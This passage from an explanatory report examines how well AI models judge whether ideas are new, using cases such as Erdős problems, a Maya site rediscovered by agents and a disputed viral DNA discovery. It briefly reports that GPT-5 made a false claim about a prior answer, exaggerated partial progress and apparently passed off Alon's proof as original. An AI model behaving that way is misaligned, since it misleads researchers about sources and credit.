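The most likely explanation is that the tests measure different things. A planted copy tests whether the model can tell that an earlier document discloses the idea, which it can do by comparing the two texts. The ICLR labels mostly record whether reviewers thought an idea was enough of an advance, which depends on what an expert would have found obvious. GPT-5.4's mistakes with retrieved papers fit this explanation. Finding the two ingredients of the distance measure in separate papers doesn't show that anyone had combined them, or that combining them was obvious. ChemoSense can be new, in that no single document describes it, without being much of an advance.

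The Idea Novelty Checker's results are also consistent with this. It labels an idea novel unless a single paper matches it on every point, so it should accept many ideas that reviewers called incremental. With Opus 4.6 on the human-only set, its F1 was 0.71 for novel ideas but only 0.41 for the others.

Liu and colleagues also ran their checks on ICLR papers in which a reviewer had attributed one of the contributions to earlier work. The conference had accepted 62 of these papers and rejected 96. ClaimNov rejected 3% of each group, and CoI-Agent rejected 10% of the accepted papers and 11% of the rejected ones. These two checks were the best at separating copies from new ideas, but their verdicts did not indicate which papers the conference had accepted.

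But disclosure is not easy to judge in practice. ClaimNov missed nearly all the generated ideas that a person judged already done. Instructions matter there too, because the same judge raised far more false alarms under Liu and colleagues' stricter rule.

Nobody seems to have asked the same judge both questions about the same ideas. Researchers could take ideas with known predecessors, show the judge each predecessor, and ask in several wordings whether that predecessor discloses every element of the idea and, separately, whether the idea is enough of an advance. If the explanation above is right, rewording should change few of the answers about disclosure and many of those about the advance. Much of the material already exists. Wiggers (2026), in *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?*, announced that Ai2 had released the study's data and code, which would also let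 others test newer models.

Until someone does this, a person checking an idea can ask separately whether an earlier document discloses the idea and whether the idea is enough of an advance. The second question is worth asking two or three times, in different words and in a new conversation each time. If the answers differ, they don't settle the question, however confident each one sounds.

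## The Erdős problems: finding old solutions and mistaking them for new ones

Whether someone has already solved a mathematics problem usually has a definite answer, while experts can disagree about whether an idea is enough of an advance. Since 2025, people have used language models to look for existing solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996 and left unsolved questions scattered through more than 1,500 papers. They have also asked models to solve the problems, and have more than once announced an old solution as new.

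### What "open" meant on Bloom's website

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, began collecting Erdős's problems on a website in 2023. He marks each one, roughly speaking, as open or solved. "Open" means that he knows of no solution. On one of the site's pages, *Erdős Problem #486*, he warns that the label reflects only his current belief, and that readers should search the literature themselves before putting much effort into a problem.

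According to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), "open" meant in practice that at least one professional mathematician had looked online for a published solution and failed to find one. The mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney had spent time on problem 490 as a graduate student and praised it to other students before finding that somebody had solved it in 1976. The 1976 paper was titled "On a problem of P. Erdős", which could have referred to any of hundreds of problems.

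Mathematicians were already correcting the open and solved labels on the Erdős problems site before they had much help from AI. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, 111 problems moved from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, some because someone rediscovered or verified an older proof. At the end of October 2025, 685 of the site's 1,105 problems were still marked open.

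### Ten published solutions, announced as new

In October 2025, Sawhney gave OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro a screenshot of problem 339, and it found a published solution on the first attempt. The problem comes from a 100-page paper that poses many others and has about 700 citations, so a person could have spent a very long time finding the citation with the solution.

Sawhney then teamed up with Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had recently joined OpenAI. For every problem marked open, they sent GPT-5 a link or a screenshot and told it to search the internet for a solution or partial progress, despite the label. It found complete published solutions to ten problems. When they checked its references, they found no case where it had pretended to have a solution, though it sometimes exaggerated partial progress.

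Sellke's announcement described the ten problems as "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then posted that "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that they had "all been open for decades". Many readers took this to mean that GPT-5 had produced ten new proofs. Bloom replied that the post was "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had only found references he hadn't known about. Weil deleted the post.

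The search correctly identified ten problems as already solved and produced a document that people could open for each. Weil then mistakenly reported the results as if "listed as open" meant "unsolved". Some of the criticism that followed wrongly blamed the model. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that it had taken answers from the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". But Sawhney and Sellke had asked GPT-5 for published solutions, and it had supplied the references.

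### A solution hidden in a stronger theorem

Problem 515 shows how a published solution can go unnoticed. It concerns entire functions, which are functions of a complex number that are differentiable everywhere, such as the exponential function. In 1961, Erdős asked whether every entire function f that isn't a polynomial has a path to infinity along which the integral of 1/|f(z)|^λ is finite for every positive λ.

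The answer was in a 1984 paper that mentions neither Erdős nor his question. That paper is about subharmonic functions, whose value at the centre of a circle is never more than their average around it. It studies integrals of e^(−F), where F is a subharmonic function. Connecting this to Erdős's question takes two steps:

1. If f is entire, log |f| is subharmonic, and so is λ log |f|.
2. If F = λ log |f|, then e^(−F) = 1/|f|^λ, which is the expression in Erdős's question.

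The question is therefore a special case of the 1984 result. Some definitions of "subharmonic" would have ruled this out, because they don't allow a function to equal minus infinity, as log |f| does wherever f is zero. GPT-5 helped Sawhney and Sellke find the passages that made the paper's definition clear. It later found a 256-page survey that mentions the connection on page 27.

Someone searching for the words or the formula in Erdős's question would probably have missed the 1984 paper. A general theorem settles all of its special cases, so anyone checking whether a mathematical idea is new has to look for stronger statements as well as matching ones. In patent law, by contrast, a more specific claim usually still counts as new after a general disclosure.

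Other solutions were hard to find for more ordinary reasons. The solution to problem 1043 is a brief comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and even the standard review of that paper omits it. Most of the work behind the comment is in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained so that Sawhney and Sellke could check it.

Sometimes it takes a small extra step to apply an old result to a problem. For problem 750, GPT-5 found a theorem about large subgraphs that split into two sides with no connections within either side. Erdős had asked for a large set of points with no connections between them. GPT-5 pointed out that the larger of the two sides is such a set, which partially answered the problem. A patent examiner would have to treat such a step as a question of obviousness, but mathematicians usually consider a result known if it follows this easily.

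### The Gemini study of 700 open problems

Two months later, a team led by Google DeepMind gave Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on Google's Gemini model, the 700 problems then marked open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Open problems given to Aletheia | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia's own checker considered possibly correct | 212 |
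| Answers that mathematicians could clearly grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Mathematically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős meant | 13 |
| Of these, already solved by someone else | 9 |
| Of these, apparently new | 4 |

The mathematicians found 137 answers fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were correct but answered a question Erdős didn't intend, often a trivial one. Most of the misunderstandings came from technical terms with more than one accepted meaning, but sometimes the website or Erdős had left out a condition. A literature search for one of these misread questions might well find nothing, because nobody had thought it worth answering.

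For five of the remaining 13 problems, Aletheia found a solution in the literature. For the other eight it gave its own argument, and people later found earlier solutions to four of them.

The first version of the paper, from January 2026, counted five apparently new solutions and eight old ones. The revised version of 5 February changed the count to four and nine by moving problem 935, which concerns repeated prime factors in products of consecutive numbers, from new to old. After the paper appeared, Wouter van Doorn, a regular contributor to Bloom's site, noticed that the part of 935 Aletheia had solved was almost identical to a question in problem 367. On 20 November 2025, about two weeks before Aletheia's run, he had posted the same construction on the page for problem 367, which is on the site where the team got its problems.

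The count of new solutions had fallen before; at one stage, the team believed there were nine. Every reduction came from sorting out the literature, not from mistakes in the mathematics. Feng and colleagues say that the longest and hardest part of the project was checking whether solutions already existed and whether they answered the intended question. They call their final classification an upper bound on novelty.

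They also say that none of the four new solutions would merit a research paper on its own, and that some are at the level of student exercises. The solution to problem 652, for example, follows immediately from published results. By the patent office's two tests, these solutions may well be new, but several would probably lack an inventive step.

### Why easy solutions tend to be old

The study found earlier solutions to nine of the 700 problems, or about 1.3%. But four of the eight problems that Aletheia solved with its own argument had earlier solutions. Someone who trusted the "open" label because it was right for nearly all the problems would have wrongly concluded that Aletheia was the first to solve those four.

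The likely reason is that a model that tries 700 problems solves the easiest ones, which other people are also most likely to have solved in passing. Feng and colleagues add that these solutions may have seemed so unimportant that mathematicians published them only as remarks or not at all. They say human mathematicians' results very rarely turn out to be redundant in this way. The share of problems that had already been solved can therefore be much higher among a model's successes than among all the problems it tried.

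The study also shows that GPT-5 missed some published solutions in October. Four of the five that Aletheia identified were for problems numbered below 1,000, which were almost certainly on the site by then. GPT-5 had therefore found at most 10 of 14 published solutions, a recall of 71%. The true recall is lower if other solutions remain undiscovered.

After the October search, Bloom, the mathematician Terence Tao and others began posting unsuccessful AI searches on the problem pages. Bubeck and colleagues call these a "soft certificate" that the literature is unlikely to contain a solution. The confidence such a search justifies depends on its recall, and a search with 71% recall could easily miss a paper.

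### When a model may be repeating a proof it has seen

A model can also present an old solution as its own work. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, two computer scientists, asked GPT-5 about a question that had interested them for years. They wanted to know the smallest number of checks needed by a code that avoids certain patterns in a network of n points. GPT-5 first gave several wrong arguments and claimed that one of the researchers had asked the question on a website and received an answer. It then gave a correct and elegant proof that at least n/2 checks, rounded down, are necessary. The researchers found a matching construction themselves, which settled the question.

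Bubeck and colleagues soon learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had posted the same result nearly three years earlier. GPT-5's proof was identical to Alon's. They conclude that GPT-5 had apparently reproduced his proof without identifying its source.

In a fresh conversation, someone then asked GPT-5 Pro what was known about the question. It gave the answer and cited Alon's paper, including the theorem number. This was a single attempt with a different version of the model, so it doesn't prove that the wording made the difference. But asking a model what is already known takes little effort, and is worth doing separately after it has produced a proof.

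Feng and colleagues call this risk "subconscious plagiarism". They checked Aletheia's logs for the four problems where it had given its own argument and people later found an earlier solution.

| Problem | Earlier source | Could Aletheia have learned it in training? |
|---|---|---|
| 397 | A 2012 selection test for China's Mathematical Olympiad team | Possibly |
| 659 | A 2014 blog post with most of the argument | Possibly, but the post leaves out a case that Aletheia covered |
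| 935 | Van Doorn's comment of November 2025 | No, he posted it after the model's knowledge cutoff |
| 1089 | A remark in a 1981 paper | Very likely, because Aletheia often mentioned the paper's sequel |

The logs show which pages Aletheia opened, but not what it learned in training. Problem 397 is a good example of the uncertainty. It asks whether certain products can be equal in only finitely many ways. Each factor is the number of ways to choose half of an even number of objects, so choosing 3 from 6 gives 20. Aletheia found a formula that produces infinitely many equal products, starting with

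C(6,3) × C(8,4) × C(100,50) = C(4,2) × C(12,6) × C(98,49),

where C(6,3) means the number of ways to choose 3 objects from 6. The Chinese test had used essentially the same problem, and a commenter on an online forum had called it "too easy". Aletheia may have seen a solution there, but a problem that suits a school competition may also be simple enough for a strong model to solve independently.

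Models can rediscover results without copying them. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, gave GPT-5 Pro the first version of a recent paper about gradient descent, a method for finding the minimum of a function in small steps, and asked it to improve the result. The paper showed that the method had a desirable property for steps of up to 1/L, where L limits how quickly the slope can change. GPT-5 Pro proved a limit of 1.5/L, while the paper's second version raised it to 1.75/L. The paper was too recent to be in the training data, and the model didn't search the web. Its proof was also quite different from the published one, and if it had copied the second version, it would presumably have given the better limit.

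In another of these experiments, the physicist Alex Lupsasca asked GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries of an equation describing waves around a rotating black hole. Its first answer, that there were only trivial ones, was wrong. After solving a simpler version of the equation without the black hole, it gave the symmetries that Lupsasca had described in a recent paper that the model couldn't access.

Whether a model copied a solution or found it independently matters for giving credit and for measuring what the model can do, but not for deciding whether the solution is new. The model's solution to Problem 935 was probably an independent rediscovery, but it wasn't new, because van Doorn had the construction first.

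### From rediscoveries to new proofs

The same mistake happened again on Christmas Day 2025. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had studied some mathematics at college, had used GPT-5.2 to solve problem 333. Barreto posted the proof and said that, to the best of their knowledge, no human had solved the problem. Within hours, another user pointed out that the answer followed from a theorem Erdős had published with a co-author in 1977, before he posed the problem.

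The Gemini team made the correction. Aletheia had already solved problem 333 in its December run by repeating the 1977 argument, and cited the paper in the last line of its answer. Barreto, who said he had made this mistake twice, asked the site's users to search the literature more carefully.

By 4 January 2026, Barreto and Price had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, about when certain numbers divide others. This time nobody found an earlier solution. Tao wrote that the AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously", although people had found similar results with similar proofs. Barreto stresses that the argument closely follows earlier human work.

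In their February paper, Feng and colleagues listed eight problems that language models had solved in full and two that they had solved in part. One of the eight, problem 281, already had a solution, but the AI's argument is different. Whether the AI's result counts as new therefore depends on whether the person is asking about the answer to Erdős's question or the proof.

Most of the early progress came from finding old papers. Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems to "solved" since October 2025, mainly through literature search. A snapshot from 17 October 2026 in Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era* shows 576 of 1,221 problems resolved, about 156 more than a year earlier. That total includes work by people as well as AI, and it doesn't separate new proofs from rediscovered ones. Willems also notes that the dates record when someone updated the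 database, not when someone first solved the problem.

The evidence of novelty is much stronger for a famous problem. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture of 1946, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Most mathematicians had believed the conjecture, and it was the subject of numerous papers, so an old counterexample would have been very hard to overlook, unlike the remark that solved problem 1089.

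The proof was also a substantial advance. It uses tools from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. The mathematician Timothy Gowers said he would have recommended it to a leading journal, the *Annals of Mathematics*, "without any hesitation", according to Quanta Magazine.

### A benchmark of problems that are still open

In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI released a test that uses Erdős problems to measure whether models can produce new mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open in August. He looked for the most difficult and interesting ones, and required that a human solution merit a paper in a high-level journal. Most had received much attention over several decades.

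Adamczewski and Bloom reason that a model can't copy the answer to an open problem, because nobody has published a full one. This holds only if the problem is really open, and in late 2025 at least 15 problems had been wrongly labeled as open. Choosing heavily studied problems makes this mistake much less likely, because many specialists have read the relevant papers. By then, people had also repeatedly used AI to search the site's problems.

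Each model had to prove or disprove the conjectures in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It had one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and no internet access. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and four other models resolved none. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra resolved five in total. One was problem 1, from 1931, which Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem".

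Lean can verify that a proof is correct, but not how much of it is new. GPT-6 Astra disproved problem 74 six times, and after a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom thought the six disproofs contained three distinct arguments. They call such comparisons subtle and subjective. They also warn that even a famous problem may need only a small change to a known method, so experts have to read the proofs before anyone can judge how much they add.

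The safeguard will weaken as people publish solutions and newer models learn them in training. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) proposes leaving out any problem solved before a model's training cutoff and comparing models on the rest.

### What may not carry over to other fields

Mathematics suits this kind of test because the question is usually fixed before anyone claims to have answered it. A solver can't make a solution new by adding details, as a researcher can make a study new by using another breed of mouse. If an earlier theorem implies the answer, a specialist can prove that it does, even if the theorem is decades old. Bloom's site also gives people one place to post earlier solutions, and enough experts read it that the claim about problem 333 lasted only a few hours.

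Few ideas elsewhere have these advantages. Someone who wants to put a copper strip in a plant pot has no numbered page where strangers will point out the 2009 article on rain barrels. That article also doesn't settle the question as a general theorem would, because copper might work in a barrel but harm a plant's roots. In experimental fields, two groups can also reach the same result with different methods or evidence, which leaves much more to argue about when both claim to have been first.

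The results may not extend even to the rest of mathematics. Most Erdős problems belong to number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models have done particularly well. Bloom told Physics World that, as far as he knew, AI "hasn't done anything interesting in category theory", a more abstract field. The searches also started from unusually precise questions. A mathematician with only a vague idea for a new theory would have to decide what counts as the same idea before a model could look for it.

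## Two announced discoveries that others said they had made first

Outside mathematics, an earlier discovery may be recorded in a map without coordinates or an unpublished draft. Records like these came up after two announcements in autumn 2026. In November, the Google researcher Pietro Miotti reported that AI agents had found an unknown Maya site in Mexico, and archaeologists replied that colleagues had published it in 2025. In September, Anthropic announced that Claude agents had discovered a repeating pattern in the DNA of viruses, and a biologist in Copenhagen said that his team already knew about it.

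### A Maya site in NASA's laser scans

Miotti tells the story as a diary in *My AI Agents (Re)discovered a Maya Site in 72 Hours*. On 18 October, while travelling in Peru, he asked several chatbots what an explorer would do with today's tools. They all suggested lidar, which maps the ground beneath a forest by firing laser pulses through gaps in the trees. Peru has little public lidar data, so his AI agents used NASA data from the Maya region. That night, 48 of them searched images of about 1,200 square kilometres of jungle for pyramids, platforms and plazas.

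By morning the agents had flagged many possible sites. Miotti told them to check which ones "haven't been discovered yet" and to search "both the literature and the archives". A few hours later, an agent replied about registration rather than discovery, saying that one major village "doesn't seem to have been registered".

The agent suggested writing to Mexico's National Institute of Anthropology and History (INAH), which keeps the official register and, the agent said, sometimes has unpublished results. Miotti sent INAH a report in Spanish on 20 October, and INAH replied the next day that it had no registered site at that location.

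Miotti announced the find in the second week of November. The original post described a site that "as far as anyone can tell, no one had reported before" (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *AI-Pilled Tech Bro Claims His Agents Found an Ancient Maya Site*). On 11 November, TechRadar's *'I think we're on the brink of a revolution'* presented the site as apparently undiscovered.

The archaeologist Sarah Parcak objected that Francisco Estrada-Belli of Tulane University had already published the site, and Estrada-Belli sent her images of it. Miotti conceded in an 11 November update to the post that the agents had missed the 2025 paper while going through the literature, "so they rediscovered it rather than discovered it".

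### Why the official register was weak evidence

INAH's reply was accurate, but it answered a narrower question than Miotti's. An unknown site can't be in the register, but a site that archaeologists know about can also be missing if nobody has registered it. A site's absence is therefore strong evidence that it is undiscovered only if known sites are rarely missing. Reading "not registered" as "not discovered" is the same mistake an OpenAI executive made in October 2025 by reading "listed as open" as "unsolved".

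Any estimate of the share of known sites in the register also has to apply to the kind of site in question. INAH's register may well include nearly every large ruin that tourists visit, but it is much more likely to be missing a hilltop that archaeologists picked out in a lidar survey a year earlier and perhaps never visited. Elizabeth Graham, an archaeologist at University College London, said that researchers know of large numbers of Maya sites that nobody has explored, excavated or mapped, according to 袁 (2026), *AI不到72小時就能找到馬雅新遺址？*, a Chinese-language article based on reporting by The Verge.

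The earlier record was on page 14 of a journal article. According to Tangermann, the article used lidar data covering 95,000 square kilometres to estimate the size of the ancient Maya population, which may have exceeded 16 million. An agent that read only the title and abstract would have seen a paper about population and had little reason to search it for one particular hilltop.

Miotti told The Verge that archaeologists customarily keep site coordinates private, and followed that custom by putting the exact coordinates in a confidential annex to the report for INAH. Without public coordinates, checking whether a site is known means comparing its image with the figures in papers, which is much harder for an AI agent than querying a database. The agents may never have found the 2025 paper, or they may have found it and failed to recognise the hilltop, and we would need a log of their searches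 to tell which.

Starting with the data would have been better. Estrada-Belli's team also used lidar from NASA, and anyone who finds something in a public dataset can look up who else has published from it and ask them. Ivan Šprajc, a co-author of the paper, said that asking INAH was commendable but not enough. But he also worries that amateurs with AI tools will flood archaeologists with supposed discoveries, and he received a message from another AI "discoverer" that same day. Specialists can't answer for every site that agents flag, even though asking one works well for a single site.

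The more candidates there are, the more likely it also is that a literature search will miss a published one. Suppose agents flag 40 sites, all of which archaeologists have already published, and a literature search finds the records of 95% of them. On average, two sites will still look new, and those are the ones people will announce. Miotti's agents flagged many places and Miotti announced the one that seemed to have no record, so the search had many chances to fail.

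### A repeating pattern in the DNA of viruses

The other case is harder to settle. Anthropic announced on 23 September, in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), that Claude had "autonomously discovered" a system in the DNA of phages, viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 agents spent 21 hours going through sequence data. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), the agents started with over 200,000 reverse transcriptases (enzymes that make DNA by copying RNA), chose 3,500 candidate systems from these, and wrote reports on 20.

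Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of a reverse transcriptase, a partner gene next to it, and a long array of evenly spaced DNA repeats, each about 200 letters long. The layout resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. In laboratory tests, human scientists found that an infecting phage's array was copied into short RNA molecules, so the repeats probably have a function. Nobody knows what it is or has shown that ART edits genes.

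Anthropic acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the reverse transcriptase, but said that Claude appeared to be the first to notice the array and the partner gene's protein. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also acknowledged that a team at Stanford had found a system "in some ways similar".

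The objection came from Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen. Carl Zimmer reported it in the New York Times, and the Irish Times reprinted his report as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched the team's work. The team used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts, and Mestre feared that Anthropic had trained later models on that material.

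Anthropic replied that it was "not aware of any previously published work describing the ART system". It also said it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its molecular biology team has no access to them.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Mestre first comes across the enzymes in unusually large phages, by his account |
| Before late September 2025 | Mestre's team knows about the repeats, by his account |
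| Spring 2026 | Anthropic forms its biology research group |
| 23 September 2026 | Anthropic announces ART |
| 27 September | The New York Times reports Mestre's objection |
| By 3 October | Anthropic denies training on user transcripts |
| 8 October | CNN reports that Mestre kept dissertation drafts and analyses in a private Claude account |
| 11 October | Anthropic's researchers post a preprint |
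| 28 October | Anthropic updates its announcement |

Mestre's position became more specific over these weeks. According to Recul, he told CNN that the two teams had "essentially the same finding", rather than similar work on related proteins. He didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his research, and said he couldn't show that it had. He thought it more likely that Anthropic's search had relied on much more existing scientific knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests.

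Later developments did not settle the dispute. In mid-October, Recul pointed out that outsiders couldn't compare Mestre's unpublished evidence with Anthropic's. The 28 October update of Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) still calls the system novel and credits Claude with the discovery.

### How the patent test treats the two cases

The patent office's definition of prior art gives a clear standard for what counts as already public, even for something that can't be patented, such as a Maya ruin. Estrada-Belli's 2025 paper easily meets that standard, although neither Miotti nor Miotti's agents found it and it was not in INAH's register.

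Even without coordinates, an archaeologist who could match the picture of the hilltop to public lidar data could locate the site. In patent terms, whether the picture disclosed the location is a question of enablement. Estrada-Belli recognised the site, although that is easier for someone who has mapped it.

Mestre's drafts would generally not count as prior art because the public couldn't read them. Sharing them with Claude through a private account doesn't change this. If the Copenhagen team publishes now, its paper will be too late to count as prior art against Anthropic's September announcement. The announcement could count against a patent application that the team files later, no matter how long the team has known about the repeats.

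Other laboratories may pose a more serious challenge to Anthropic's claim. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the New York Times, "Many of us know about these systems." If they learned about the systems from a public conference talk or poster, that source could be prior art, but a private conversation probably isn't. Shipman also doesn't specify in that remark which parts of the systems they knew about. ART as Anthropic describes it would lack novelty only if a single public source had already disclosed the enzyme, the partner gene and the repeats together.

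Some critics complained instead that the finding was too small an advance to call a discovery. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the biologist Lucas Harrington thinks finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part. In that view, the discovery is working out what the system does. This is closer to an objection about inventive step, and it would apply even if nobody had seen the repeats before.

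### Public, known, seen by the model, and credited

Anthropic's reply about published work and Mestre's statement about unpublished work can both be true. Much of the argument mixed together four questions that have different answers.

| Question | Maya site | Viral DNA pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Was it public? | Yes, in a 2025 paper | Mestre's work was not; other public sources are possible |
| Did somebody know about it? | Yes | Mestre says so, and Shipman says many people knew of such systems |
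| Did the earlier work reach the model? | The agents missed it in their search | Anthropic denies it, and Mestre can't show it |
| Who deserves credit? | Estrada-Belli's team, for mapping the site first | Disputed |

Dated drafts could show whether Mestre knew about the pattern first. An independent biologist could read them under a confidentiality agreement and check whether they describe the array and the partner gene, or only the enzyme and some repeats. That would test the claim that the findings are "essentially the same" without making the team publish before it is ready.

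The drafts couldn't show whether the information reached Claude. Two teams examining the same viral DNA can independently see the same repeats, and one of Anthropic's agents remarked that it could see the array "by eye". Similarity is therefore weaker evidence of copying here than when GPT-5 produced a proof identical to Noga Alon's, because there are many ways to write a proof. An error or arbitrary choice that the agents' reports shared only with the Copenhagen drafts would be stronger evidence. Even the team's nickname for the enzymes, "jumbotrons", would be hard to explain as a coincidence if it appeared in the reports. Anthropic's training records would be better evidence still, but outsiders can't inspect them.

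If Anthropic keeps user conversations as separate as it says, Claude could have helped Mestre draft a dissertation about the repeats and later reported, in good faith, that it had found no earlier work on them. Privacy requires that separation, so people who rely on a model's novelty check should not expect it to warn them about a rival's unpublished work, even if the rival uses the same model every day.

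The Maya case shows that a model can also overlook earlier work that is public. The agents were supposed to be searching the literature, but they missed the 2025 paper.

Scientists usually give priority to whoever publishes first, which favours Anthropic over Mestre. But publication dates don't settle how to divide the credit between Claude and the people who worked with it. Bot Mutiny notes that, according to Anthropic's technical report, the first search ran "without human intervention", but that in a second phase the authors directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. Ilya Finkelstein, of the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Graham questioned the word "discovery" for the Maya site, because local communities usually know about such places before archaeologists do. She still praised Miotti's use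 of AI to trace the mounds in the lidar data.

### Why two disputes don't give an error rate

These two cases can't show how often AI-assisted discoveries turn out to be old. Both attracted attention because somebody objected, and only the Maya case is a confirmed miss. News outlets have little reason to report that a specialist checked a claim of novelty and found nothing wrong, so counting disputes would make mistakes look more common than they are.

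But other mistakes may never become known. A dispute starts only if someone who knows the earlier work hears about the new claim, recognises the match and says so in public. Posts about Miotti's find spread widely on social media, and Anthropic is one of the best-known AI companies. The same claim from an unknown person in a small field might go unchallenged for years. The message that Šprajc received from another AI "discoverer" suggests that such claims are not rare in archaeology, but it does not show how many are wrong.

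To estimate how often this happens in one field, researchers would have to collect every AI-assisted discovery announced over, say, a year, including those that nobody disputed. Specialists would then search for earlier publications and ask the laboratories most likely to have unpublished results. They should report published and unpublished earlier work separately, because a better literature search could have found only the published work.

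## How sure one can be after a search finds nothing

Miotti's agents found no record of the Maya site in the literature, although a 2025 paper had published it. An empty search still makes it more likely that an idea is new. How much more likely depends on two numbers. The base rate, p, is the chance, judged before the search, that someone had already done the idea. The other number, r, is the chance that the search would find a defeating document (one that discloses the whole idea) if one exists.

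### The chance that the idea is old anyway

Suppose someone searches for earlier work on 1,000 ideas, half of which are old, and finds a defeating document for 49% of the old ones. The search comes back empty for the other 255 old ideas and, if it produces no false matches, for all 500 new ones. Of the 755 ideas with an empty search, 255 are old, or 34%. In general,

chance that the idea is old = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)].

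If the search instead found 90% of the defeating documents, it would find nothing for 50 old ideas and 500 new ones, so an idea for which it found nothing would have a 9% chance of being old.

| Base rate (p) | r = 49% | r = 75% | r = 90% | r = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 3% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 34% | 20% | 9% | 1% |
| 80% | 67% | 50% | 29% | 4% |

The calculation is easier in odds, because an empty search multiplies the odds that the idea is old by 1 − r. If the odds start even and r is 90%, they fall to 1 to 10, or one chance in eleven.

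If 10% of ideas have already been done, a search that finds nothing can make someone 95% sure that an idea is new as long as r, the search's chance of finding prior work that exists, is at least 53%. If 50% have been done, r must be at least 95%. If 80% have, it must be at least 99%, which few searches can plausibly reach.

False matches change these figures only slightly unless they are common. If the person reading the results wrongly matched a tenth of the new ideas to an earlier document, fewer searches on new ideas would find nothing, and the 9% would rise to 10%.

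The base rate should come from the most similar group of ideas for which someone has counted how many were already done. In the Gemini study, people found earlier solutions to about 1% of the 700 Erdős problems, but to half of the eight that Aletheia solved with its own argument. Someone with a new AI-generated solution should start from 50%, even though that figure rests on only eight cases. If no similar group exists, calculating the result for a low and a high base rate shows whether the exact rate affects the decision.

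### Why average recall is not r

Claude Opus 5's searches returned, on average, 48.7% of the documents that patent examiners had cited. The quantity r is the chance of finding enough documents to defeat the idea, so this average can't be used as r. Suppose a search finds each document with a probability of 49%, independently of the others.

| What would defeat the idea | r | Chance that the idea is old (p = 50%) |
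|---|---|---|
| Any one of three documents | 87% | 12% |
| One particular document | 49% | 34% |
| Three documents in combination | 12% | 47% |

The third row applies only to inventive step. Searches with the same recall can therefore be fairly reassuring or almost worthless.

Other differences mostly make r lower than recall. The collection that Wang and colleagues built contains every cited document, while a real search can fail because the document is not in the database. Someone also has to open the document and recognise what it discloses. If a database covers 80% of the places where the idea might have appeared, the search finds 90% of what is there, and the reader recognises 90% of what the search finds, r is about 65%. If the idea was equally likely to be old or new before the search, finding nothing would leave a 26% chance that it is old.

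### What a rejection means

The base rate also determines how far to trust a verdict that an idea has already been done. Liu and colleagues found that ClaimNov caught about 97% of disguised copies with a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, while Si and colleagues' check caught all of them with a false-alarm rate of 96%. The table applies these rates to 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are old.

| | ClaimNov | Si and colleagues' check |
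|---|---|---|
| Old ideas rejected (of 100) | 97 | 100 |
| New ideas rejected (of 900) | 14 | 864 |
| Share of rejections that are right | 88% | 10% |
| Old ideas among those that pass | 3 of 889 | 0 of 36 |

A rejection from Si and colleagues' check leaves the chance that the idea is old at 10%, where it started.

ClaimNov's good result holds only if old ideas are as easy to catch as planted copies. In the two groups that people checked by hand, it rejected only one of the 26 ideas they considered old. At that rate, it would reject about 4 of the 100 old ideas here, and only 4 of its 18 rejections would be right. An idea that passed would still have a 9.8% chance of being old, compared with 10% before the check. Twenty-six ideas are too few for a precise estimate, but the difference between 97% and 4% is too large to ignore.

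### Testing a search on papers one already knows

The simplest way to estimate r is to check what share of the relevant papers the searcher already knows turn up in the search. The review *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) did this with 83 papers from the reference lists of the two closest earlier surveys. Its search found 95% of them, with a 95% confidence interval from 88% to 98%. The review calls this "relative recall" because it measures the search only against those two lists.

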